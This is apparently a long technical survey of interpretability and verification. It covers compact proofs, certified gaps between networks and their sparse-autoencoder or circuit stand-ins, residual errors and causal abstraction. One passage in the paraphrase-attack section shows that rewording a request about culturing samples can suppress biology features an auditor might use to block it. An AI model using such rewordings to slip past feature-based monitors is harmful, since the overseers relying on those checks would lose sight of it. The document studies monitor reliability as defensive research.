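The Max-of-K models have no ReLU layers, which make up a large part of real language models. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a network with 512 ReLU neurons that adds two numbers modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours, so 40 + 30 gives 11. The network has one layer, and its attention is fixed rather than learned, so most of the interesting computation happens in the neurons. It gives the correct answer for all 3,481 possible pairs of numbers.

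Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent each number as a point on a circle. For a few frequencies k, the network stores cos(ka) and sin(ka) for the input a, and does the same for b. It then gives each possible answer c a score that depends on cos(k(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer. Researchers had not explained how the neurons compute this score from the points on the circles, and had checked that they do so only by running them on every input.

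Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c)),

where the angle φ runs from −π to π. Each neuron has its own angle and contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve. For one frequency, the angles are about 0.05 apart on average, so the rectangles are narrow and their total area is close to the integral.

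This interpretation leads directly to a proof, because the error of such an approximation depends on the widths of the rectangles and the slope of the curve. The bounded part of the curve has a slope of at most 2, so a rectangle that is 0.05 wide and has the right height at its centre is off by at most 0.05 at its edges. The program adds up these errors to get a bound that holds for every a, b and c. The amount of computation depends on the number of neurons rather than the number of possible questions.

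For the network's four main frequencies, the proven error bounds range from 48% to 70% of the average size of the integral, while the actual errors are 3% to 5%. A bound below 100% is still informative, because guessing zero every time, without knowing anything about the neurons, would give an error of 100%. But the bounds apply to the neurons' approximation of the integral, not to the network's accuracy, and they are probably too loose to prove that the network always gives the right answer.

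The bound is loose partly because it adds up errors from different places as if they never cancelled. Some rectangles overlap and others leave gaps, so the errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate the cancellation with little compute. This resembles the problem with the leftovers in Max-of-K, even though the overall algorithm here is very well understood.

They repeated the analysis on 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151 networks, each neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output, as the explanation requires. These 100 networks had 358 main frequencies between them, and the actual errors were small for 82% of those frequencies. For this group, the median limit on the integration error was 47% of the limit from guessing zero.

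The work also corrected the earlier description of the network, which included an extra factor, |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, that makes the scores almost vanish for some pairs of inputs. The formula explained 86% of the variation in the scores with this factor and 98% without it. Yip and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a weaker second frequency in most neurons, usually twice the main one, which supports the right answer when the main score is close to zero. A description can therefore be essentially right about the main mechanism and still omit something that makes the network more reliable.

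Modular addition is a group operation, a rule for combining two things into a third. Another example is performing one shuffle of a deck of cards after another. Wu and colleagues wrote compact proofs for networks trained on group operations. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), they showed that a more detailed explanation gives a tighter bound for the same length of proof. This supports the claim from Max-of-K that better explanations give tighter bounds when proof length is fixed.

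### Proofs from automatically learned features

People had to study each of these networks and write a new argument for each task, which would be infeasible for a large language model. *Interactions between crosscoder features*, which Gross co-wrote, proposes a general recipe based on a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations in many layers at once from a single list of features. In principle, the recipe would apply to any model that has a crosscoder.

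The proof would start with the features that the crosscoder finds for each text in a dataset, and calculate how well the model would perform if the reconstruction were perfect. It would then bound the error of the reconstruction layer by layer. If e is the limit on the error before a layer, the limit after it is

K · e + t,

where K is the largest factor by which the layer can multiply a difference between two inputs, and t is the new error from treating the layer as a simple operation on features. If K is 2 and t is 0.01 in every layer, an error of zero at the start can grow to about 10 after ten layers.

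The new error t includes the effect of interactions between features. A ReLU neuron's response to two features at once can differ from the sum of its responses to each, so a proof may have to consider a huge number of combinations. The simplest version of the recipe keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron for each input and treats the rest as error. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounts for only 30% of the total on average, so the error is large.

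Training can reduce this error. When the researchers penalised interactions while training the crosscoder, the strongest feature's share rose to 80%, but the reconstruction error also rose by about 20%. With a milder penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in a middle layer preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance, compared with 10% without the penalty. Even with all their features, however, the reconstructions got worse with depth, preserving over 90% of the model's performance in the first layer but only 13% in the last (measured against removing that layer's output).

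The resulting bounds are informative for individual ReLU layers but uninformative for the model as a whole. Even a successful proof would guarantee performance only on the dataset used in it, unless someone extended the argument to other inputs. The method is therefore mainly useful for measuring how much of the model the features explain.

### What Gross thinks would help

Gross thinks the biggest problems in scaling up compact proofs concern randomness, and he distinguishes two kinds of noise. One kind consists of small terms that do nothing useful anywhere in the network. In 2025 he was advising projects on whether developers could fine-tune networks to suppress these terms. A proof would then apply to the fine-tuned network, which is fine as long as people use that one.

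Other terms are noise for one circuit but needed by another, so developers can't just remove them. For example, a network may represent many features as directions that are almost at right angles, so that they barely interfere. Random directions in a high-dimensional space usually have this property, but checking a million of them means comparing about 500 billion pairs. Gross suggests choosing the directions systematically instead, so that a short argument limits the overlap between any two. Computer scientists call this derandomisation. Nobody has shown that a large language model could be rearranged in this way without losing performance.

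He also sees a role for AI systems in finding the proofs. When an AI system explains neurons in words, its explanations may sound good but be wrong, and they are hard to grade. A proof is much harder to game, because anyone can check the bound and measure how much computation the check takes.

Gross told Filan that he hadn't yet met a fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up. His 2024 paper more cautiously leaves open whether the approach can work for larger models, since that depends on whether interpretability can explain those models faithfully. The results so far seem to justify the caution. In Max-of-K, the proofs that needed the least compute lost most of the accuracy to noise, even though one pattern in the attention scores was about 500 times as strong as the next.

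## Can the gap between a network and its simplified stand-in be certified?

Compact proofs need a new hand-written argument for each task. A more automatic approach gives a verifier both the network and its simplified stand-in and has it bound the faithfulness gap, the largest difference between the two over a stated input set. This gap is the e in premise 2 of a conditional bound, so proving a limit on it establishes that premise. Researchers have done this for small image classifiers. For language models, they have certified single layers, mostly with limits too large to be useful.

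### Stand-ins that err in one direction

An early method avoids measuring the gap by building a stand-in that can be wrong in only one direction. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, merge the neurons of a ReLU network in a way that never lowers its output. Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂).

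To merge the two neurons, we keep the larger of the two weights on each input and add up the outgoing weights:

y′ = 2 · ReLU(2x₁ − x₂).

Because the inputs are never negative, the merged neuron is at least as large as either original neuron, so y′ ≥ y everywhere. The maximum of y′ is 4, which proves that y never exceeds 4, although the true maximum of y is 3.

Suppose the specification requires an output of at most 3.5. The smaller network violates it at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where y′ = 4, but the original network outputs 3 there, so the counterexample is spurious. The method then splits a merged neuron and tries again. In the worst case it restores the original network, so merging never leads to a false proof.

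Merging is safe only for neurons that affect the output in the same way, so the method first splits each neuron into as many as four copies. This expands the ACAS Xu aircraft networks from 300 hidden neurons to as many as 1,200 before any merging. The verifier Marabou still solved more specifications with the method than without it, 58 of 90 compared with 35, with a limit of 20 hours each. For the specifications it solved both ways, the median time fell from about 18 hours to 17 minutes. On 900 questions about small input changes, Marabou solved 805 with merging and 893 without it, though merging was usually much faster.

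Modern verifiers solve ACAS Xu tasks in under two minutes, so these times are mostly of historical interest. But the logic provides exactly what a conditional bound requires, which is a proof, from the way the stand-in is built, that it never underestimates the network's output.

### Merging neurons that barely change

*Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) builds a stand-in for one input set at a time. Over a small set, the outputs of many neurons barely change. For example, suppose three neurons stay between 0.99 and 1, and a neuron in the next layer weights them by 2, −1 and 0.5. For every input in the set, their total contribution is between 1.475 and 1.51. The method deletes the three neurons and adds this interval to the next layer's constant. Any limit a verifier proves for the smaller network, with the interval included, also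 holds for the original on that set.

On three networks that classify handwritten digits, the reduced versions kept 5% to 15% of the neurons on average. They were still enough to prove that all 100 test images would be classified correctly when each pixel could change by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

More aggressive merging gives smaller networks but looser bounds. In a network with sigmoid neurons, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, one setting kept 24% of the neurons and preserved 69% of the proofs possible for the full network. A stricter setting kept 42% of the neurons and lost no proofs. Ladner and Althoff point to another method that shrinks the ACAS Xu networks to ten neurons, but its output ranges can have a radius of 10¹⁷.

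Similar behaviour on sampled inputs is not enough for a proof. *DeepAbstract* (2020) groups neurons that behave alike on some inputs. This makes the network much smaller, but according to Ladner and Althoff, 80% to 90% of the neurons remain when the method must provide formal error bounds. Pruning, which deletes weights or neurons, and quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits, usually come without such bounds.

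A network reduced in this way is valid only for the input set it was built for and subsets of that set. It is also no easier for a person to read, since the method merges neurons that are nearly constant, whether or not they represent the same thing.

### Proofs about a compressed language model

Compression can also lead to a guarantee about new data. Suppose a coding scheme, fixed in advance, can store a model in k bits, and the model makes a mistake on a fraction r of n independent training texts. There are at most 2ᵏ such models. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all of them at once shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training texts, the model's error rate on new texts from the same distribution is at most

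r + √((k · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

With 100 million texts, δ = 0.01 and a model of one million bits, the square root is about 0.06. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, which take up about two billion bits at 16 bits each. The square root is then about 2.6, and the bound is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1.

Theorists have obtained informative bounds for language models by compressing them heavily, but these bounds apply only to the compressed model. If the original gives a different answer on a fraction q of new texts, its error rate could be up to q higher. A fresh sample of texts would give an estimate of q, but it would also give an estimate of the original's error rate without any compression. The bound is also on an average over texts, so it doesn't limit what happens on a prompt an attacker chooses.

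### Circuits that provably agree with the network

Hadad and colleagues certify the gap between an image classifier and a circuit inside it. The circuit is a subset of the network's components, and researchers run it by fixing the others at chosen values, which is called patching. Hadad and colleagues join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. They then use α,β-CROWN to try to prove that the observable, the difference between the two output scores, stays within a tolerance.

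They define three guarantees. Input robustness means the circuit agrees with the network, within the tolerance, on every input in a region around given images. Patching robustness means the circuit still agrees on the given images when the components outside the circuit take any values they could have on inputs in a region. Minimality means the circuit has no unnecessary parts.

Their basic algorithm starts with the whole network and goes through its components one at a time, deleting each one only if the verifier can prove that the rest still agrees with the original network. The usual approach checks agreement on sampled inputs instead. The table compares the two approaches for input robustness, over 100 circuits per dataset. Sizes are averages, counted in neurons for the digits and in image filters for the other datasets.

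| Images | Sampled circuits that agree on the whole region | Size, sampled | Size, certified | Average time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

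The algorithm guarantees that every certified circuit agrees with the network on the whole region, because it starts from the full network and deletes a part only when it can prove that the agreement still holds. The more interesting result is that the certified circuits are only slightly larger than those found by sampling. However, certification takes thousands of times as long as sampling, which takes less than a second.

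The results for patching are similar. When researchers find a circuit by setting the other components to zero, 38% to 58% of the circuits pass the stricter test, depending on the dataset. When they use average values instead, 33% to 63% pass. The certified circuits all pass and are about the same size, but each one takes up to 90 minutes to find.

Minimality can be defined in more than one way, because a circuit may contain a group of components that can be deleted together even when no single component can be. Suppose three components contribute x, 5 and −5 to an output. Deleting either constant alone changes the output, but deleting both doesn't, so an algorithm that deletes one component at a time keeps all three. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if every circuit that agrees with the network still agrees after more components are added.

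They also give conditions that ensure this. The verifier has to certify both kinds of robustness, with a patching region that includes the input region. Any combination of values that the components can reach separately must also be reachable by all of them at once, which is demanding because they all respond to the same image.

A circuit may not be the smallest possible even if no group of its components can be removed. To look for the smallest, Hadad and colleagues search for groups of components whose removal breaks the agreement. Every valid circuit must contain at least one component from each group, which sets a lower limit on its size. In some runs the basic algorithm found a circuit of this size, which proves that no smaller circuit is valid.

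These proofs establish premise 2 for the actual weights of a trained network. But the verifier has to analyse the network and the circuit together, so using the circuit saves no work when there is only one specification to prove. It could save work when there are many specifications about the same region, because each further proof would need only the circuit.

### Paraphrase attacks on replacement networks

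For language models, the usual stand-ins are replacement networks, such as sparse autoencoders and transcoders. In 2026 Ladner and Althoff studied how stable these networks' features are when someone rewords a sentence. They took sentences from Wikipedia articles, picked a word with several meanings in each, and changed the text before it. The smallest change replaced one word with a synonym, a larger one replaced all the content words, and in the largest a language model rephrased the sentence.

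For each sentence, they recorded the activations that the rewordings produced at the chosen word and found the smallest box containing them. They then searched the box for the point whose 20 strongest features differed most from those of the original sentence. The table gives the overlap between these two lists of 20 features, averaged over layers. The overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists that share 10 features have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33.

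| Model | Replacement network | One synonym | All synonyms | Rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
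| Llama 3.2 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

In the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder, the overlap for rephrased sentences was 0.05, or about two shared features out of 20. A more thorough search could find lower overlaps.

In one example, the sentence "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online" activates four biological features in Gemma 2, including ones for mould and cell biology. Allowed changes include replacing "someone" with "somebody". The search found a point in the resulting box where all four features had dropped out of the top eight. An auditor who used these features to decide whether to block requests might let this one through.

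But this point is a list of activations, and Ladner and Althoff don't show that any sentence produces it. A box contains many combinations of values that never occur together in the model. The table shows how easily the features change within boxes of this size, but probably overstates how much an actual paraphrase changes them.

A change in features may also be correct. GPT-2 itself predicted a different next token for 21% of the rewordings that replaced one word with a synonym, and a faithful stand-in should reflect such changes. An autoencoder that always activated the same 20 features would have perfect overlap but provide no information about the model. Stable features are useful only if the stand-in also matches the model, which requires a separate proof.

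### Certified gaps in GPT-2 and other models

Ladner and Althoff call a stand-in network δ-equivalent to the model on a set of activations if, for every activation in the set, each of its output numbers is within δ of the model's. To certify δ, they build a difference network, which sends the same activations through both the model's layer and the stand-in and subtracts the results. A verifier then bounds this difference directly. Suppose that for x between −1 and 1, the layer's output is 3x with an error of up to 0.1, and the stand-in's output is 2.9x with an error of up to 0.2. Both outputs lie between −3.1 and 3.1, so bounding them separately gives a difference of up to 6.2. If the verifier subtracts the formulas first, only 0.1x and the two errors remain, so the difference is at most 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4.

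The calculation can be practical even when the replacement network is large. GPT-2's autoencoder has 24,576 features for activations with 768 entries. The method works out how each feature behaves over the box, then combines the features' linear parts into a single 768 × 768 table. A typical calculation for one sentence and one layer takes about 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

The verifier gives an upper bound on the smallest valid δ, and an attack that searches for large differences gives a lower bound. In layer 1 of GPT-2, the certified upper bound for the autoencoder is typically below 1, which is still substantial because rewording a sentence can change the model's own activations by about as much. Both bounds rise in later layers, so loose bounds alone don't explain the growing gap. Ladner and Althoff think the gaps in the later layers are arguably too large for meaningful interpretation.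 Transcoders generally have larger gaps than autoencoders, as expected, because they have to approximate a calculation rather than reproduce their input.

In layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the median certified limit for the autoencoder is 0.23 with one synonym, and attacks find a median difference of 0.055. For rephrased sentences, the certified limit is 1.9 and the attacks find 0.19. The bound is looser for rephrased sentences partly because this autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest of its 131,072 features. Over the boxes for these sentences, for more than 99.9% of the features, the verifier typically can't determine whether the feature is among the 32.

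The certificates are themselves conditional, because each layer's box is built from sampled rewordings and may not contain the activations that others produce. A certificate holds for a new rewording only if that rewording's activations fall inside the boxes. Anyone can measure the gap directly for the rewordings that Ladner and Althoff ran.

A small gap doesn't make a stand-in informative, either. Because z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), an autoencoder with two features for each of the 768 entries in a GPT-2 activation vector can reproduce any activation exactly. Its δ is zero on every set, but its features are just the original entries split by sign, so they are no easier to interpret.

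### Training stand-ins to have smaller gaps

Ladner and Althoff fine-tuned GPT-2's layer 6 autoencoder with a penalty on the size of the set of possible errors over a whole region. This lowered the certified limit by about 90% and cut the average number of active features on an unchanged sentence from 74 to 14, which makes the features easier to inspect. However, the autoencoder became slightly worse at reconstructing ordinary sentences.

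The remaining gap is very large. The median certified limit after retraining is about 50, while the boxes typically extend only about 0.7 from their centres. For a quarter of the test sentences, the limit is above 870.

A second experiment used boxes in which all 768 entries can vary by the same amount. The table gives the median certified limits for the original autoencoder and for versions retrained with the same penalty.

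| Allowed change in each entry | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

For the smallest boxes, the retrained autoencoder has a larger certified gap than the original. Retraining therefore seems to trade some accuracy near ordinary inputs for smaller errors further away.

It also did little to stabilise the features. Of the 20 strongest features for a sentence, only two or three provably stay in the top 20 everywhere in the box. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to the fragility of GPT-2. The proof method probably contributes too. It counts a feature as safe only if fewer than 20 others could ever match its lowest value, and it includes those others even if no single activation in the box would make them all that strong at once.

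### From one layer to the whole model

Ladner and Althoff propose to certify a whole model by verifying it block by block, where a block is an attention layer and the layer after it. The first block's box would contain all the allowed rewordings. For each block, the verifier would calculate which activations the block can output and check that they fit inside the next block's box. If they always fit, every allowed rewording would stay inside the boxes, and the certificates for the separate layers would no longer depend on sampling.

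At present they don't fit. In layer 6 of GPT-2, the box is about five times too small, and enlarging it would make the certified gap much larger. In the table above, raising the allowed change from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the retrained autoencoder's limit from 95 to about 18,000. This is only a rough guide, because the boxes in the table have a different shape from the ones around paraphrases. Ladner and Althoff also suggest giving the verifier more time, or retraining parts of the language model so that its activations spread out less.

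Even if every box fitted, errors could still build up when transcoders replace the model's layers and run in sequence, because each transcoder receives the errors of those before it. This doesn't happen when autoencoders are only used to read the model's own activations, since an error at one layer doesn't affect the next.

As in the crosscoder recipe, each layer multiplies the incoming error by some factor and adds a new one. A transformer layer adds an update to its input, so if an error of size e changes the update by at most 0.5e, the factor is at most 1.5. If each of 12 layers adds a new error of 0.01, the total is at most

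0.01 · (1 + 1.5 + 1.5² + … + 1.5¹¹) ≈ 2.6.

The error from the first layer alone grows to about 0.87. If the layers passed errors on unchanged, the total would be 0.12. The difference is much larger in deeper networks. For Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the same calculation gives a total error of about 760 with a factor of 1.5 and 0.26 without amplification.

If each layer multiplied errors by 1.5, each stand-in would have to be accurate to about 0.0004 to keep the total error below 0.1 over 12 layers. If each layer multiplied errors by 0.9 instead, the total would never exceed 0.1, however deep the model. A bound for a whole model therefore depends as much on how much the layers amplify or shrink errors as on how accurate the stand-ins are.

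Researchers can avoid the build-up for a single input by measuring each stand-in's error and adding it back, so that the replacement model matches the original exactly. Ladner and Althoff object that this partly defeats the purpose, since the stand-in is supposed to reproduce the mechanism by itself. The corrections also change with the input, so a guarantee for a set of inputs would have to bound every correction the set could require.

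## How much does the part left out of the description matter?

For language models, verifiers can so far bound the residual only one layer at a time, and the bounds are mostly loose. Researchers can measure the residual directly on ordinary text. They have found that it contains information the model uses, and that a description can fit well on average and still be misleading.

### What sparse autoencoders miss

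The residual is the difference between an activation and a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. Researchers usually report the share of the activations' variance that the reconstructions fail to explain. A small share can still mean a large residual. If an autoencoder leaves 10% of the variance unexplained, the residual's length is typically about √0.1, or 32%, of the activation's distance from the average activation.

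Larger autoencoders make smaller errors, but the errors seem to level off above zero. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied these errors in 329 autoencoders for the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They used 247,000 activations to fit a linear formula that predicts each error from the activation that produced it. On new data, the formula predicted 15% to 72% of the variance in the errors, depending on the autoencoder, and usually 70% to 95% of the variance in their squared length. It would have predicted none of it if the errors were noise unrelated to the activations. Larger autoencoders also made large errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

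The predictable part of the error shrinks as autoencoders grow, so it probably includes features they haven't learned yet. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small linear channel to autoencoders to capture some of this predictable error. Verifiers handle linear formulas exactly, so the channel shouldn't make a proof much harder.

The unpredictable part is harder to reduce. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, using larger autoencoders left its size about the same when the number of active features was fixed. Using more active features shrank it but made the description harder to read. A better method for choosing the active features reduced the total error slightly and left the unpredictable part almost unchanged. Engels and colleagues also trained new autoencoders on each part of the error. These failed to explain 59% of the variance in the unpredictable part and 54% in the predictable part.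 The difference is small, but it fits their view that the unpredictable part contains fewer undiscovered features.

Both parts of the error affect what the model does. When Engels and colleagues replaced the activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with reconstructions, the model got worse at predicting text. Adding back either part of the error improved its predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. The damage also depends on the layer, and was much worse in later layers for the crosscoder reconstructions described earlier.

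An error's direction matters as well as its length. Engels and colleagues cite a finding by Wes Gurnee that autoencoder errors damage a model's predictions more than random changes of the same length. In later studies, the difference disappeared when the random changes pointed from one real activation towards another. Models therefore seem more sensitive to changes in directions in which their activations normally vary, and autoencoder errors tend to lie in such directions. A bound that uses only the error's length has to assume that the error points in the direction to which the model is most sensitive, and these findings suggest that this assumption is less pessimistic than it sounds.

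### Small singular values

Another way to simplify a network is to drop the components of its weight matrices with the smallest singular values. The compact proofs for Max-of-K treated these components as noise, which was close to true for that network.

In larger models, some of the weakest patterns in the weights are useful. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared the weights of three language models with random matrix theory, which predicts the range of singular values in a large table of random numbers. Some of the trained tables had values above this range, as expected, but some also had values below it. In one layer of BERT, an early Google model, the patterns whose singular values fell below the range were closely aligned with directions in which the activations vary. Their overlap was above 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with a best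 match of a little over 0.1 for a random direction among BERT's 768 dimensions.

Staats and colleagues then deleted patterns from Pythia, a family of open models built for research, a tenth at a time. Deleting the strongest tenth always did a lot of damage. But in the feedforward layers, which process each token separately, deleting the weakest tenth did more damage than deleting a tenth from the middle. The tables that process the output of attention were less sensitive to deletion overall.

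Staats and colleagues also tested BERT on yes-or-no questions. When they deleted the weakest tenth of its patterns before fine-tuning, accuracy stayed within the normal variation between training runs, but when they deleted them after fine-tuning, it fell sharply. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes the weak patterns, and warn that deleting these from an aligned model could remove its alignment. However, they didn't test any safety behaviour, and the BERT result has a simpler explanation, which is that fine-tuning could repair the damage only when it came after the deletion.

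A weak pattern can matter because its effect is its strength times the size of the activation along it. A pattern with strength 0.1 and activation 50 contributes 5, while one with strength 2 and activation 1 contributes 2. A cutoff on singular values therefore can't establish premise 2 of a conditional bound, which limits the gap between the network and its description, without a limit on the activations as well.

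### Simplified models on new inputs

A residual that is tiny on the inputs used to measure it may be larger on other inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to close brackets in the right order, so that "([" is followed by "]" and then ")". The training data had 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. The models also closed brackets almost perfectly in arrangements that were absent from the training data.

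Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second attention layer by keeping only the few strongest directions in the vectors it compares. With four directions, the simplified model matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, the original still worked, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated what the original could do.

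Another simplification, which gave all the attention to the single highest-scoring token, erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original model on every test except sentences nested more deeply than those in the training data, where it was slightly more accurate than the original. This kind of error is worse for safety because the description looks more reliable than the network.

The same problem appeared in models that predict the next character of computer code. When Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head that seems to help copy earlier names, the model kept as few as 75% of its correct predictions on repeated names in Java, the language it was trained on. In other programming languages, the share fell as low as 61%. But it didn't clearly drop on Java code with deeper nesting, so a description doesn't fail on every new kind of input. All of these models were small,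 and the experiments simplified only one component at a time.

These failures undermine premise 2, because the error on familiar inputs doesn't limit the error on the whole input set S. Premise 1 can still be true, because it concerns only the description. Friedman and colleagues accept that fitting the description to a wider range of inputs might help, but some features may still be too weak to be included. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network that computes an easy feature and a hard one. Keeping only its two strongest directions preserves perfect accuracy on the easy feature, but accuracy on the hard feature stays at chance unless at least four directions are kept. This confirms that low-variance directions can matter in a trained network, though this one is very small.

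A partial solution is to choose the observable before simplifying. Suppose the observable is a + 20b, where a typically varies by 1 and b by 0.1. Ranking the variables by variance keeps a and drops b, although b changes the observable twice as much as a does. Ranking them by their effect on the observable keeps b. However, b might vary by 0.1 in the available data and by 5 elsewhere in S, so a proof still needs a bound on b over all of S.

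### Different features from different training runs

If a network had one true list of features, researchers could hope to find the whole list and check it for dangerous ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether training finds the same list every time. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then matched features between the two autoencoders and counted a match as shared if the two features' input weights pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) and their output weights did too.

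The two autoencoders shared 42% of their 32,768 features for a layer of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, but only 30% of about 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. For example, one run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The closest match in the other run responded to fragments of words, often in other languages. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run still appeared in none of the others.

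The result depends on the type of autoencoder. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller autoencoders with a different activation function, found that runs shared over 90% of their features. Paulo and Belrose confirm that this older type is more stable. Longer training increased the overlap, while adding features reduced it, so larger autoencoders don't seem to converge on a single list of features.

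*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders of different sizes, from 768 to 98,304 features for GPT-2. The study added features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one and measured whether the reconstruction improved. Some features improved it, which means the smaller autoencoder had missed information. Others made it worse, because the smaller autoencoder already represented the same information in another form.

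Larger autoencoders also combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder can describe each coloured shape using six features with two active at a time, or nine features, one for each combination, with only one active. Training favours having few active features, so a large autoencoder may learn the nine. Leask and colleagues found such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the first one's features. It split an "Einstein" feature into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size of the autoencoder to suit the task.

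Having several valid descriptions doesn't weaken either premise. The six features and the nine features can each represent every coloured shape exactly, and a bound proved with either set is true. Missing features weaken premise 2 because they add to the error e, but measuring e over the whole input set accounts for them.

A more serious problem arises when the observable is itself a feature, because the meaning of even a valid proof can then depend on the autoencoder's random seed. Paulo and Belrose mention researchers' hope of using a full list of features to check that a model never lies. Suppose the specification is that a "lying" feature never exceeds 0.1. An autoencoder from another training run might have no such feature, or might split it into five that each stay below 0.1 while their sum does not. It is safer to define the observable from the model's outputs, or from a fixed direction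 in its activations, before training any autoencoder. For lying, writing such a definition may be the hardest part.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

Causal abstraction compares a network with an algorithm under interventions, so it seems to offer stronger evidence than reconstruction error. But without limits on the translation between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, a match is almost meaningless. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under their assumptions, an unrestricted translation lets any algorithm that solves a task match any network that solves it, even if the two work in completely different ways.

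The most important assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer. A complicated enough translation can then identify the input from the activations and look up the value the algorithm would have calculated. Another assumption is that every layer has activations that lead to each possible output, so after an intervention the translation can choose activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. The translation supplies the algorithm's values, and the network only has to preserve enough information about its input. The remaining assumptions are that the inputs can be listed one by one, that the network has room for the algorithm's steps, and that it solves the task.

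Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such translations can be learned in practice. They used sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm first checks the order of the names and then picks one. When the translation was a neural network, the algorithm matched Pythia models with random weights on 100% of the interventions tested. It could also be made to match the two smallest models, which never learned the task. When the translation was linear, the match was close to perfect only for a fully trained model.

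This matters most for claims about what happens inside the network. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, and therefore that it agrees with the algorithm on ordinary inputs. The match was supposed to show that they would also agree when something disturbs the activations, as separation of scales requires. A perfect score with an unrestricted translation provides little evidence of that, or of premise 2 on inputs outside the test.

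The natural response is to restrict the translation, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) does by using linear translations that can't make any vector longer. This restriction also helps with bounds, because errors in the fine detail can't grow in translation (the factor k in the result by Beckers and colleagues is at most 1).

A linear translation will miss any variable that the network encodes non-linearly. It isn't clear how often this happens. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), researchers had found non-linear variables in small networks trained for research, but knew of no example in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues read the evidence differently and think some concepts are encoded non-linearly.

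*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear translations can also mislead, by linking unrelated features to imitate a variable the researcher is looking for. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural. Stricter translations are less prone to this but fail on tasks that need more flexibility.

Counting the translation as part of the description partly protects conditional bounds from this problem. A verifier then has to analyse the translation too, and the proof is harder if the translation is a deep network. This removes much of the incentive to use a complicated translation, though it doesn't determine which translation is right.

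### Training simpler networks

Instead of searching for a better description, developers could train a network that is easier to describe, for example one in which most weights are zero. Suppose a neuron reads 768 activations, the description gets each of them wrong by up to 0.01, and every weight is 0.1 or −0.1. The worst-case error in the neuron's input is

768 · 0.01 · 0.1 ≈ 0.77.

If training leaves only ten non-zero weights of size 0.5, the worst-case error falls to 10 · 0.01 · 0.5 = 0.05. Having far fewer connections to explain also makes a complete description more realistic.

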